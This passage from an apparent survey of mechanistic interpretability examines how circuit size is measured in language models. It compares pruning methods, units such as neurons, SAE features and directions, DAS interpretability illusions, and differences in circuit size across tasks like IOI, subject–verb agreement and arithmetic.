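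Chen and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue that the circuits are all active in normal operation, and that the model's computation is spread over many partly redundant mechanisms. Their smallest circuit, which has three edges, is a reason for caution. The edges run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. This circuit picks the right name 86.7% of the time. Nothing reaches the head's queries and keys, so the head averages over all the words instead of attending to particular ones. Wang and colleagues had classed this head as one that lowers the logits of names it attends to. The circuit probably picks the right name because the head lowers the logit of the repeated name, which appears twice, more than that of the other name. That would be a shortcut created by the ablation, quite unlike how the name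 movers work in the full model.

The score also makes it easier for many circuits to qualify. A circuit counts as right if the correct name comes out ahead by any margin, so a circuit with 86.7% accuracy could have a very low faithfulness score. Stricter requirements reduce the variety of circuits. The least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 34% when Edge Pruning had to match the full output distribution, compared with 6% when it only had to get the answer right.

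There is also a theoretical argument that many circuits should exist. GPT-2 small has more than 10^1,900 possible circuits of 1,000 edges. If edges contribute roughly additively, and there are more circuits than distinguishable outputs on the test prompts, two circuits must give nearly the same output. With a large enough surplus of circuits, some such pair will share few edges. But each extra prompt multiplies the number of distinguishable outputs, so the argument works best for small test sets. It also proves only that two circuits agree with each other, and assumes that they agree with the full model.

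### Why reported sizes are upper bounds

If researchers could find the smallest circuit for a task, the existence of other circuits would matter less for measuring size. They cannot check every possible circuit, because GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads alone form about 2 × 10^43 subsets. A clever method might avoid most of that work, but there are limits to how well any method can do in general.

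Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied these limits for multi-layer perceptrons, the kind of network inside a transformer's MLP blocks. One version of the problem is to find a circuit with at most a given number of neurons that produces the same output as the full network on a single input. They proved that many such problems are NP-hard, which means that unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Making the network shallow does not remove the difficulty in general, and for many versions no fast algorithm can even guarantee a circuit close to the smallest.

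These are worst-case results. Trained networks may be easier cases, and a search may sometimes find the smallest circuit, but it is hard to know when it has.

An example from Hadad and colleagues shows how a search can stop too early. A toy model takes two bits, a and b, and has six components. Their outputs are b, a, a, a XOR b, a XOR b, and 0, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The model combines all six with XOR. The duplicates cancel, so the answer is always b. Each of these circuits gives the right answer on every input:

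| Components kept | Size | In what sense it is minimal |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 6 | At least one component is essential |
| First to fifth | 5 | Removing any single component breaks it |
| First, second and third | 3 | Removing any single component breaks it |
| Second and fourth | 2 | Removing any group of components breaks it |
| First | 1 | No smaller circuit exists |

Greedy pruning drops the sixth component and then stops at five, because removing any other single component changes the answer. It stops there even though the first component alone is enough. Hadad and colleagues proved that if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, greedy pruning does reach a circuit from which no group of components can be removed. The dip in Elimadi's curve shows that language models do not always meet this condition.

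When the condition holds, researchers can also find a lower bound on circuit size. If removing some group of components always breaks the model, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that group. The smallest set with a member from every such group therefore cannot be larger than the smallest faithful circuit. On small image networks, some greedily pruned circuits matched this bound, so no smaller faithful circuit exists. The tools that provide these guarantees are slow and do not yet scale to large models. On handwritten digits, Hadad and colleagues needed about ten minutes to find a circuit that provably matches the network on all slightly altered versions of the test images, while ordinary pruning took a third of a second.

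The circuit sizes in the language-model studies are therefore upper bounds on the size of the smallest circuit. If a search finds a circuit of 1,000 edges for one task and one of 4,000 for another, the smallest circuit for the second task could still have only 800 edges.

### Comparisons with everything else held fixed

Researchers who compare circuit sizes can reply that they do not need the true minimum, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high can still show which of two people is heavier. Elimadi makes a modest version of this claim, saying that the study compares the smallest circuits one fixed method finds at stated targets. A difference in size should reflect a difference between two models if they do the task equally well and the researcher uses the same target, ablation and search for both and shows the whole curve.

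The reply deals fairly well with the existence of many circuits. The 20 IOI circuits of Chen and colleagues (2026) had almost no edges common to all of them, but their sizes ranged only from 684 to 1,134 edges. The number of edges a search returns can therefore be far more stable than the particular edges. This supports the reply only partly, because every run used the same penalty on the number of edges, and that penalty helps determine the size.

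Showing the whole curve also deals with part of the threshold problem. If one model's curve is above the other's everywhere, the same model has the smaller circuit at every target. If the curves cross, readers can see where. Elimadi's result then becomes the narrower claim that the robust model needs fewer edges for IOI at 90% and above.

The reply is weaker on the search itself. Using the same method on both models is fair only if it works equally well on both. Adversarial training makes a model's predictions less sensitive to small changes in the token vectors, so it could also make the slopes that EAP-IG relies on more accurate. The standard model's long flat stretch might then mean that EAP-IG ranked some important edges too low, and that a better search would find a much smaller circuit. Elimadi tried a second attribution method, which performed far worse on both models and reversed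 their order by area, but a bug in the implementation could explain these results. Running a learned mask on both models would be a more useful check, since it does not rely on a single ranking of edges.

Models that do a task in the same way can also have circuits of different sizes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compared the internal representations of GPT-2 and Pythia models on IOI. Their measure is close to 1 when two models' mechanisms cannot be distinguished from their representations alone. It averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. Earlier researchers had found that larger Pythia models use the same procedure for IOI as smaller ones but need more components for it. A larger circuit therefore does not by itself show that a model uses a more complicated procedure.

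Researchers can't hold everything fixed when comparing tasks, because each task needs its own score and its own corrupted inputs. Elimadi swapped two names for IOI and changed the start year to one ending in 01 for Greater-Than, and there is no obvious way to make those two changes equally severe. Some of the difference between 1,000 edges for IOI and 128 for Greater-Than may come from how much information each change removes.

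## Whether to count heads, neurons, learned features or directions

Even after fixing the target, the ablation and the search method, a researcher has to decide what to count. Suppose two neurons take the values 3 and 1 on one prompt, and 1 and 3 on another. Both values change, but their sum stays at 4 and only the difference between them changes, from 2 to −2. A researcher would find two relevant units when counting neurons, but only one when counting directions in activation space. In real models, the choice of unit can change the count by a factor of 100.

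### More features than neurons

Superposition could explain why the gap gets so large. It is the sharing of neurons between concepts, and it motivated the weight-sparse models. Researchers call these concepts features, and one example is "the subject is plural".

Two neurons can hold three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

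The model can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction and setting negative results to zero. If only b is active, with strength 1, the dot products are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, which become the correct values 0, 1 and 0. If a and b are both active with strength 1, the model reads each as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once.

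A task that depends only on b uses one of the three features (33%) but both of the neurons (100%).

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers don't know the features in advance, so they train a sparse autoencoder to look for them. It splits an activation x into

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a learned direction, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active. On any one input, fᵢ(x) is zero for most features. The vector b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. Training rewards a small ε and few active features. The SAE has more features than the activation has dimensions. For example, a common set of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features per layer for a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions.

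A transcoder is a similar network that predicts an MLP block's output from its input. It uses a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can trace a circuit through these features instead of the block's neurons.

### How to find a feature circuit

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) developed a procedure that many later researchers have followed. They insert SAEs throughout the model, so that each activation becomes a sum of features plus an error term. The error term restores whatever the SAE missed, so the model's output does not change. Each feature and error term at each token position becomes a node in a graph.

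They then run the model on pairs of sentences such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and estimate how much the preference for "is" over "are" would change if one node took its value from the other sentence. They compute this estimate with a version of integrated gradients that uses ten steps. Nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold form the circuit, and a similar calculation selects the edges. They obtain a size-faithfulness curve by lowering the threshold, which makes the circuit larger.

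In feature circuits for subject–verb agreement, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma-2-2B's. In neuron circuits, it took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. The feature circuits also looked more complete, since ablating a few of their nodes eliminated the models' performance, while doing the same with neurons took hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

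These results made neurons look like a poor unit, but Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of the residual stream and the blocks' outputs. They also excluded the first third of each circuit from the faithfulness test, because early nodes tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

### The same task in MLP neurons

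Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B with MLP neurons, here meaning only the values inside an MLP block after its nonlinearity. They used mean ablation and the same four kinds of agreement sentence, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like". At similar faithfulness, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates.

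The likely reason is that neurons form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture gives those coordinates a special role. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with individual neurons. Nothing similar happens to the output coordinates. The output matrix multiplies each neuron's value by a list of 4,096 numbers, so a single active neuron can change all 4,096 coordinates of the block's output. Rotating the output coordinates and adjusting the surrounding weights to compensate would also change the number of relevant coordinates without changing the model's behavior.

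The gap is wider when each count is expressed as a fraction of its total. Each block in this model has 14,336 neurons, 3.5 times as many as it has output coordinates, so a hundredfold difference in count becomes about a 350-fold difference in the fraction engaged. Mondorf and colleagues based their claim that complex operations engage more of activation space on counts of coordinates in the attention and MLP blocks' outputs, so their 39% for swapping two strings could be a much smaller share of the model's neurons.

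With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE feature circuits. When Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the size difference disappeared. RelP helped much less with SAE features, so at least part of their earlier advantage arose because integrated gradients ranked neurons badly. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than output-coordinate circuits and close in size to feature circuits.

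Some neurons in the Llama circuit have roles that fit the task. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, and one in layer 29 responds just before forms of the verb "to be". Arora and colleagues also repeated a case study that other researchers had done with transcoders. The model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, so it has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total score of the five most likely next words. They picked out 23 of these with clear descriptions, which fell into the same kinds of groups as the transcoder features. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

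Even so, a few neurons can have many connections. In a separate test on the agreement task, Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed the weakest edges between them. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness.

### 226 features or 2,242 neurons

Li and Subramani got a different result in Gemma-2-2B. Across their six tasks, circuits averaged 226 SAE features or 2,242 MLP neurons. Removing the features did about as much damage as removing the neurons, which suggests that a circuit can be described with about a tenth as many features as neurons.

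Much of that factor may come from how they chose the units. For each example, they kept the top 10% of neurons, or about 24,000 of the 239,616 in the model. For features, they kept 10% of only those whose activation differed between the clean and corrupted prompts, which was 1,070 to 3,110 out of 10,700 to 31,100 per example. The feature sets were therefore 8 to 22 times smaller than the neuron sets before the researchers narrowed them to the units that recurred across examples. Neither kind of circuit had to reach a faithfulness target, so the comparison also doesn't hold faithfulness equal.

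The two kinds of unit also come from different parts of the model. The SAEs read the residual stream, which adds up the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP blocks. If 20 neurons each add a little to a "plural" direction, ablating one residual-stream feature can remove their combined contribution, while a count of neurons would include all 20. The result from Arora and colleagues is the better guide to relative size because they let size vary and compared faithfulness directly, but it covers only one simple task.

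### The denominator of a feature count

A model has a fixed number of neurons, but the number of features depends on how large an SAE the researcher trains. The SAEs that Li and Subramani used for their main comparison have 425,984 features across the model's 26 layers. A wider set for the same model has 1,703,936.

| Unit in Gemma-2-2B | In the circuit | In total | Engaged fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
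| MLP neuron | 2,242 | 239,616 | 0.94% |
| Feature, narrower SAEs | 226 | 425,984 | 0.053% |
| Feature, wider SAEs, if the circuit stayed the same size | 226 | 1,703,936 | 0.013% |
| Feature that differs between the two prompts | 226 | 10,700 to 31,100 | 0.7% to 2.1% |

The third row is hypothetical. Arora and colleagues compared the same two SAE widths on subject–verb agreement in this model and found that width made little difference to circuit size, although wider SAEs tend to split a feature into several more specific ones, which could make the circuit larger. If circuit size stays about the same, a researcher could cut the engaged fraction to a quarter of its value by training a larger SAE, without changing the model.

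Dividing by the number of features that are active or that respond to the task avoids most of this problem. Elimadi's 343 features for IOI are 2.8% of the SAE's 12,288 features but 21% of those active on the task. The number of active features is still partly the researcher's choice, because it depends on how strongly training rewards sparsity. Li and Subramani picked SAEs with about 100 active features per token, and sparser ones would have given a smaller total.

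### What the SAE leaves out

Feature counts can also miss part of the circuit that is in the error term ε. On the prompts that Li and Subramani used, the SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer and 53% at layer 22. A remainder that large could easily contain information about the task, although variance is not the same as task information.

For example, if an activation contains a "plural" signal of strength 10, and the SAE's plural feature captures 6 of it, the other 4 are in the error term. A circuit made of this feature plus the untouched error term passes on the full signal, and a researcher who counts only features would report a size of one. The feature alone passes on 6. If the researcher ablates the feature but not the error term, 4 still gets through, so the feature looks less important than the signal is.

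Li and Subramani ablated features in this last way, holding the error term at its value on the clean prompt. Marks and colleagues instead included error terms in the circuit as nodes. When they removed the error terms in the residual stream, the models were severely disrupted, which limited how faithful any circuit could be. Removing those in the attention and MLP blocks did less harm. An error term counts as one node, but in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream it is a vector of 2,304 numbers. A circuit of 100 features and one such error term therefore has 101 nodes, although the error term could carry more information than all the features together. Arora and colleagues also allowed error terms in their feature circuits, but their neuron circuits have none, so the feature circuits are larger than their node counts suggest.

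### One neuron at six words

Arora and colleagues count a neuron once for each token position where it matters, so the 200 neurons in the Llama circuit may be fewer than 200 different neurons. In "The secretaries near the cars", a layer 19 neuron that responds to plural subjects is in the circuit at "secretaries", "near" and "cars", so it counts three times.

The denominator has to include positions as well. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons and this sentence has six positions, including the start-of-text marker, so there are about 2.75 million places where a neuron could matter. Two hundred is 0.007% of those places. If all 200 were different neurons, they would be 0.04% of the model's neurons. Li and Subramani add up a unit's scores over all positions and count it once, so the figures of 200 and 2,242 use different units and come from different models.

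Counting a unit separately at each token position lowers the engaged fraction only if the unit matters at just a few positions. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so one head is 0.7% of them. A 15-token sentence has 2,160 pairs of head and position. A head that matters only at the last token accounts for one pair, or 0.05% of the total, but a head that matters at every token accounts for 15 pairs, which is 0.7% again. Adding tokens that are irrelevant to the task also adds pairs, so the fraction falls even if the circuit stays the same.

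Summing an edge's scores across positions also affects which edges a search finds. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* notes that an edge that scores 100 at one word and −100 at another adds up to zero, and so ranks last. An edge with a small effect at every word can also outrank one with a large effect at a single word. On IOI in GPT-2 small, switching between signed scores and absolute values before summing changed 17% of the top 1% of edges, while using different sentences changed only 4%.

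The study scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges for the links that attention makes between positions. On Greater-Than, circuits found this way matched the faithfulness of ordinary ones with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of the reduction arises because an ordinary circuit must keep an edge at every position or at none. If an edge matters at only one of 15 words, the ordinary circuit keeps 14 unnecessary copies. The full position-aware graph is much larger than the ordinary one, with 25.7 million edges for one form of the IOI prompt in Llama-3-8B.

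Scores for single positions are hard to average across sentences of different lengths. The researchers therefore had a language model divide the sentences into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. Each span then counts as one position, so the size of a circuit can depend on how finely someone divides the sentence.

### How many dimensions carry a signal?

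Researchers can also measure how much of activation space a task uses by asking how many dimensions of a layer they must swap to change the model's behaviour. For the two neurons at the start of this section, the answer is one. The prompts gave the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3). The direction v = (1, −1)/√2 measures the difference between the neurons, and the two activations have the values √2 and −√2 along it. Replacing the first value with the second gives

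(3, 1) + (−√2 − √2) · v = (3, 1) + (−2, 2) = (1, 3)

One direction carries the whole difference, although both neurons change.

In a real model, researchers have to search for such directions. The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, a 2023 paper, introduced. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, write its central step as

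ĥ = A⁻¹( (I − D) A h_target + D A h_source )

The researcher proposes a variable that the model might store, such as whether the repeated name comes first or second in an IOI sentence, and picks a layer and token position to search. The model then runs on two prompts that differ in this variable, giving activations h_target and h_source. The matrix A, usually a rotation, rewrites both in new coordinates. D selects the first k of these, and the researcher copies their values from the source to the target. A⁻¹ converts the result back to the original coordinates, giving ĥ, which replaces h_target as the model finishes its run on the target prompt.

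A starts out arbitrary, so the swap has little effect at first. Gradient descent then adjusts A, while the model's weights stay fixed, until the model answers as though the variable had taken its value from the source prompt. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs on which the model does this. The smallest k that gives high accuracy is an estimate of how many dimensions encode the variable. Researchers at first had to try different values of k by hand, but Boundless DAS, a version described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number of dimensions through a mask with values between 0 and 1.

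The estimate depends on whether the researcher proposed the right variable. In one of the original DAS experiments, a small network seemed to store whether one word entails another, but that representation could be broken down into the identities of the words. In the other, the network stored whether two things were equal, and that representation could not be broken down into the things compared.

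### A part that does more than the whole

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used DAS to look for the position signal in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, which determines whether the name movers ignore the first name or the second. They swapped activations at the last word between pairs of prompts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with the first two names reversed. They then measured the percentage fall in the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A fall of 100% makes the two logits equal, and a larger fall gives the wrong name the higher logit.

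| What they swapped, at layer 8 | Fall in logit difference | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| All 3,072 neurons of the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the space of those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |

In the residual stream, one of 768 dimensions is enough to carry the signal. Makelov and colleagues found support for this with another method. Without training on the model's answers, they calculated which direction most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the names, and swapping along it gave a fall of 111.5%. One direction is 0.13% of the dimensions at one layer and one word, but that is the size of a single yes-or-no signal. The whole task also needs several heads to produce the signal and others to use it.

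Swapping one direction inside the MLP block removed almost half of the logit difference, even though swapping the whole block slightly helped the model give the right answer. From the whole-block swap alone, the block would not seem to carry the signal.

Makelov and colleagues explain how this can happen with a network of three hidden units. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, because it is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

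Suppose x = 1 and we copy from a run with x = 5 along the direction that combines the first two units equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect if the network stored x along that direction, yet the swap leaves the third unit unchanged. The first unit supplies the difference between the inputs, and the direction passes that difference to the second unit, which is normally dormant.

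This can easily happen in an MLP block because its output matrix reduces 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of their MLP direction and swapped along the remainder, the fall shrank from 46.7% to 13.5%, so most of the apparent effect depended on a part of activation space that doesn't affect the rest of the model. They consider the residual stream less prone to this problem, and recommend checking that a direction still works without its disconnected part.

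### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call such a result an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop DAS, object that this definition is too broad because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also argue that the illusions found in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, though they credit the criticism with advancing the field.

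The three-unit network shows why the definition is hard to make precise. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden coordinates can turn the "illusory" direction into the one that produces the output, and the other two into a disconnected and a dormant unit. Nothing in the network makes one description more correct than the other. Makelov and colleagues argue that real transformers are different, because such a rotation would have to mix the internal activations of an MLP block with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

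The MLP block in GPT-2 small is similarly ambiguous. It could contain two signals about the names' positions that normally cancel out, with the swap changing only one of them, in which case the signal is real but has no net effect. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, because their results suggest that a direction like this exists in almost every MLP block between two components that communicate, and it would be odd for a model to contain so many signals that cancel out. Under either description, if swapping a whole component changes nothing, a direction inside it should not count as part of what the task normally uses.

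### Activations the model never produces

Moving a dormant unit away from its usual value puts the model in a state that it does not reach by itself. Grant and colleagues show that other interventions do this too. In their geometric example, a model's normal activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside it, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that swapping single coordinates will eventually produce points outside the normal activations for almost any shape those activations form, except a box lined up with the axes.

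They then measured the effect in real models for three methods: shifting activations by the average difference between two groups of inputs, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. With each method, the altered activations were further from the normal ones than two samples of normal activations were from each other.

Whether this matters depends on the researcher's claim. A change that cannot affect any later layer doesn't undermine claims about the model's output. A change that activates a dormant pathway still supports the claim that k dimensions are enough to control the answer. It doesn't show that the model normally uses those dimensions to produce the answer, which an engaged fraction based on directions requires.

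Grant and colleagues added a penalty to DAS for moving activations away from their normal range. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this made the altered activations more normal without making the swaps less accurate. A version that penalized only the dimensions thought to carry the variable also made swaps work better on unfamiliar inputs, though they tested this only on small synthetic tasks. They present the penalty as a first step because it discourages all unusual activations, including harmless ones, and not just those that trigger a dormant pathway.

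## How circuit size differs between tasks and between models

Circuits for different tasks differ in size even when researchers use the same unit, ablation, search method and faithfulness target. Hanna and colleagues (2025) made the broadest such comparison. They ranked edges with EAP-IG in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and looked for the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness on each of ten tasks. They mainly wanted to know whether models separate language from thought, as some neuroscientists believe the human brain does, but the circuit sizes also show which tasks use more of a model.

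### Grammar, knowledge and looking things up

Half of the tasks are "formal", meaning they test the form of language, such as choosing "never" over "ever" or forming the plural of a made-up noun. The other half are "functional" and use language for something else, such as reasoning or recalling a fact. The table lists the tasks whose circuits Hanna and colleagues describe as small or large, with accuracy averaged over the five models.

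| Task | Group | Prompt | Answer | Circuit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Formal | The keys on the cabinet | are | 0.71% of edges | 95% |
| Gendered pronoun | Formal | The heroine went home because | she | Small | 99% |
| Country's capital | Functional | France, whose capital, | Paris | Small | 95% |
| Category of a word | Formal | Roses are a type of | flower | Large | 98% |
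| IOI | Functional | Mary and John ... John gave milk to | Mary | Large | 68% |
| Entity tracking | Functional | The apple is in Box F ... Box F contains the | apple | Large | 78% |
| Coloured objects | Functional | I see an orange textbook ... What color is the textbook? | orange | 3.00% of edges | 87% |

The two grammatical tasks have small circuits, but whether a task is formal or functional does not predict circuit size very well. Naming a category has a large circuit even though it is a formal task, while the functional task of naming a capital has a small one. Both tasks depend on stored knowledge, so knowledge tasks do not reliably use more of the model than grammar tasks do.

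The other three large circuits belong to tasks where the model has to find something earlier in the prompt and repeat it. These circuits also share more edges than most, with an average intersection over union of 0.27, compared with a median of 0.11 for all pairs of tasks. They may therefore be large for the same reason, so I would not count them as three separate pieces of evidence that functional tasks need more edges. Greater-Than is the clearest reasoning task in the set, and in GPT-2 small it needed far fewer edges than IOI at the same target.

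The circuits for different tasks partly overlap. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included all the MLP blocks, and that most of the edges shared by all the circuits connected one MLP block to another, at all depths. They call this an "MLP backbone". If the backbone made up 0.35% of the model's edges, excluding it would leave 0.36% in the agreement circuit and 2.65% in the coloured-objects circuit. The coloured-objects circuit would then be about seven times as large as the agreement circuit, rather than about four times.

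The size of the backbone is unclear. Hanna and colleagues report that excluding it cut each circuit to half its size or less. But edges common to all circuits must also be in the agreement circuit, so on average they cannot exceed 0.71% of the model. Removing them from the coloured-objects circuit would leave at least 2.29% of the model, well over half of that circuit. Perhaps the exclusion covered every edge between shared components, including edges that only some tasks use.

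Circuits took up a much larger fraction of the model, about 25% on average, when measured in whole components, because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges. Counting single coordinates of the components' outputs gave similar percentages.

### Other differences between the tasks

The fourfold gap in circuit size between agreement and coloured objects could partly come from how the tasks were scored. Hanna and colleagues used a difference in probabilities for agreement and a difference in logits for coloured objects. Probabilities level off near 0 and 1, so a circuit can come close to the full model's probabilities while its logits are still far off.

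Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the right one leads by 6 logits on the clean prompt and trails by 6 on the corrupted one. A circuit gives the right answer a lead of 3. Measured in logits, faithfulness is (3 + 6) / (6 + 6), or 75%. In probabilities, the leads are 0.995, −0.995 and 0.905, so faithfulness is (0.905 + 0.995) / (0.995 + 0.995), or 95%. The circuit therefore meets the 85% target only when faithfulness is measured in probabilities. However, Hanna and colleagues also scored the pronoun task in logits, and its circuit is still small.

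The corrupted inputs also differ. For agreement, only the subject's grammatical number changes, while for coloured objects, both the colours and the object being asked about change. The coloured objects circuit must therefore identify the right object as well as find its colour.

An edge has more chances to matter in a longer prompt, and these circuits count it once no matter at how many token positions it is used. The agreement prompt in the table has 5 words and the full coloured-objects prompt has 20. But "Roses are a type of" also has 5 words and has a large circuit, so length alone does not explain the differences.

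Accuracy is harder to separate from circuit size, because three of the four large circuits belong to the tasks with the lowest accuracy in the table. A model that often fails may use different procedures on different prompts, and the circuit would have to include them all. Naming a category is again the exception, with 98% accuracy and a large circuit.

However, the accuracies are not all comparable, because Hanna and colleagues scored the tasks differently. For agreement and pronouns, they counted an answer as right if the right words were more probable than the wrong ones, but for IOI, the right name had to be more probable than every other token in the vocabulary. This stricter test helps explain why these models scored only 55% to 79% on IOI, even though the much smaller GPT-2 small almost always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

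### The same expressions with different instructions

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) removed several of these differences. They gave models the same arithmetic expressions with different instructions. "The answer to 2 * 12 + 3 = is" calls for 27, while "The spelled-out form of 2 * 12 + 3 = is" calls for "two times twelve plus three". Both tasks use the same length-matched pairs of clean and corrupted expressions and the same type of score, a logit difference.

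They ranked edges with EAP-IG and compared circuits at three sizes: the top 2.5% of edges, the top 5%, and the smallest set with faithfulness above 85%. They used the 85% circuits to check their findings on overlap and did not compare tasks by size. Still, the faithfulness of the 2.5% circuits shows which tasks could reach 85% with that share of the edges:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2-2B |
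|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 1.60 | 1.13 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Gendered pronoun | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Expression to words | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Words to expression | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Maths word problem | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| Category of a word | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Parsing a sentence | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 1.26 |
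| Arithmetic in digits | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Parsing an expression | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.24 |

A value of 0.85 or more means 2.5% of the edges were enough. A lower value means the task needed more, unless its curve had already risen above 0.85 at a smaller size and fallen back. On this reading, all five models need at most 2.5% of the edges to spell out an expression and more than that to calculate its value. Prompt length, corrupted input and type of score are the same or nearly the same for both tasks, so they can't explain the difference.

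Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, which makes the contrast between the tasks less clear. In the spelling-out task, that token depends only on the first number, so the circuit just has to turn "2" into "two". The arithmetic answer depends on all three numbers and both operators. The result fits the idea that more computation engages more of the model, but the spelling-out task involves hardly any computation.

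Other rows of the table don't fit that idea well. In the expression-parsing task, the model picks which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first. The task requires no arithmetic, and four of the five models almost never get it wrong, yet its circuits have some of the lowest faithfulness in the table. The models answered only 11% to 37% of the grade-school word problems correctly, but 2.5% of the edges were enough in four of the five models. The score for a word problem measures whether the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the same problem with different numbers, so a circuit can reproduce that preference even if the model usually outputs something else.

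The table's results for grammar and categories match those of Hanna and colleagues. Agreement and pronouns needed at most 2.5% of the edges in every model, while naming a category needed more in four of the five models. This support is only partly independent, because Kisako and colleagues took these tasks from the earlier study and used the same search method. They also calculated faithfulness for each pair of prompts before averaging, which can inflate the average and may be why one agreement circuit scored 1.60.

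The arithmetic circuits could probably be smaller. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit found for word problems scored 0.61 on arithmetic in digits, slightly better than the 0.58 scored by the circuit found for that task. Both contain 2.5% of the edges, so EAP-IG did not find the best set of that size for arithmetic. If EAP-IG ranks edges less accurately for arithmetic than for spelling, some of the apparent difference in size between their circuits comes from the search method.

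### String operations

Mondorf and colleagues linked circuit size to complexity by studying ten string operations. They used a learned mask to find each operation's circuit in a 58-million-parameter model with separate stacks of layers for reading the input and writing the output.

Of the ten operations, copying a string had the smallest circuit, with 13.3% of the attention and MLP blocks' output coordinates. Prepending, which puts the second of two strings before the first, had the largest, with 39%, and appending was near the upper end. The circuit for removing the first of two strings was notably larger than the circuit for removing the second.

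The most informative comparison is between copying and repeating, because repeating a string amounts to copying it twice. Mondorf and colleagues trained masks for both operations with a range of penalties on size. They measured how closely each circuit's output distribution matched the full model's, on a scale where 1 means identical. This measure differs from the faithfulness ratio used for the other studies.

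| Penalty on size | Copy: match | Copy: size | Repeat: match | Repeat: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.228 | 2.2% | 0.106 | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.833 | 10.5% | 0.734 | 13.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.943 | 13.3% | 0.951 | 19.9% |
| 0.00001 | 0.992 | 16.2% | 0.982 | 32.4% |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 29.8% | 0.994 | 64.8% |

Repeating, the composite operation, took about 1.5 times as many coordinates as copying at a match of around 0.95. Copying reached a match of 0.992 with 16.2% of the coordinates, while repeating took four times as many, 64.8%, to reach 0.994. The ratio between the two tasks therefore depends on the target match, as it does for IOI and Greater-Than.

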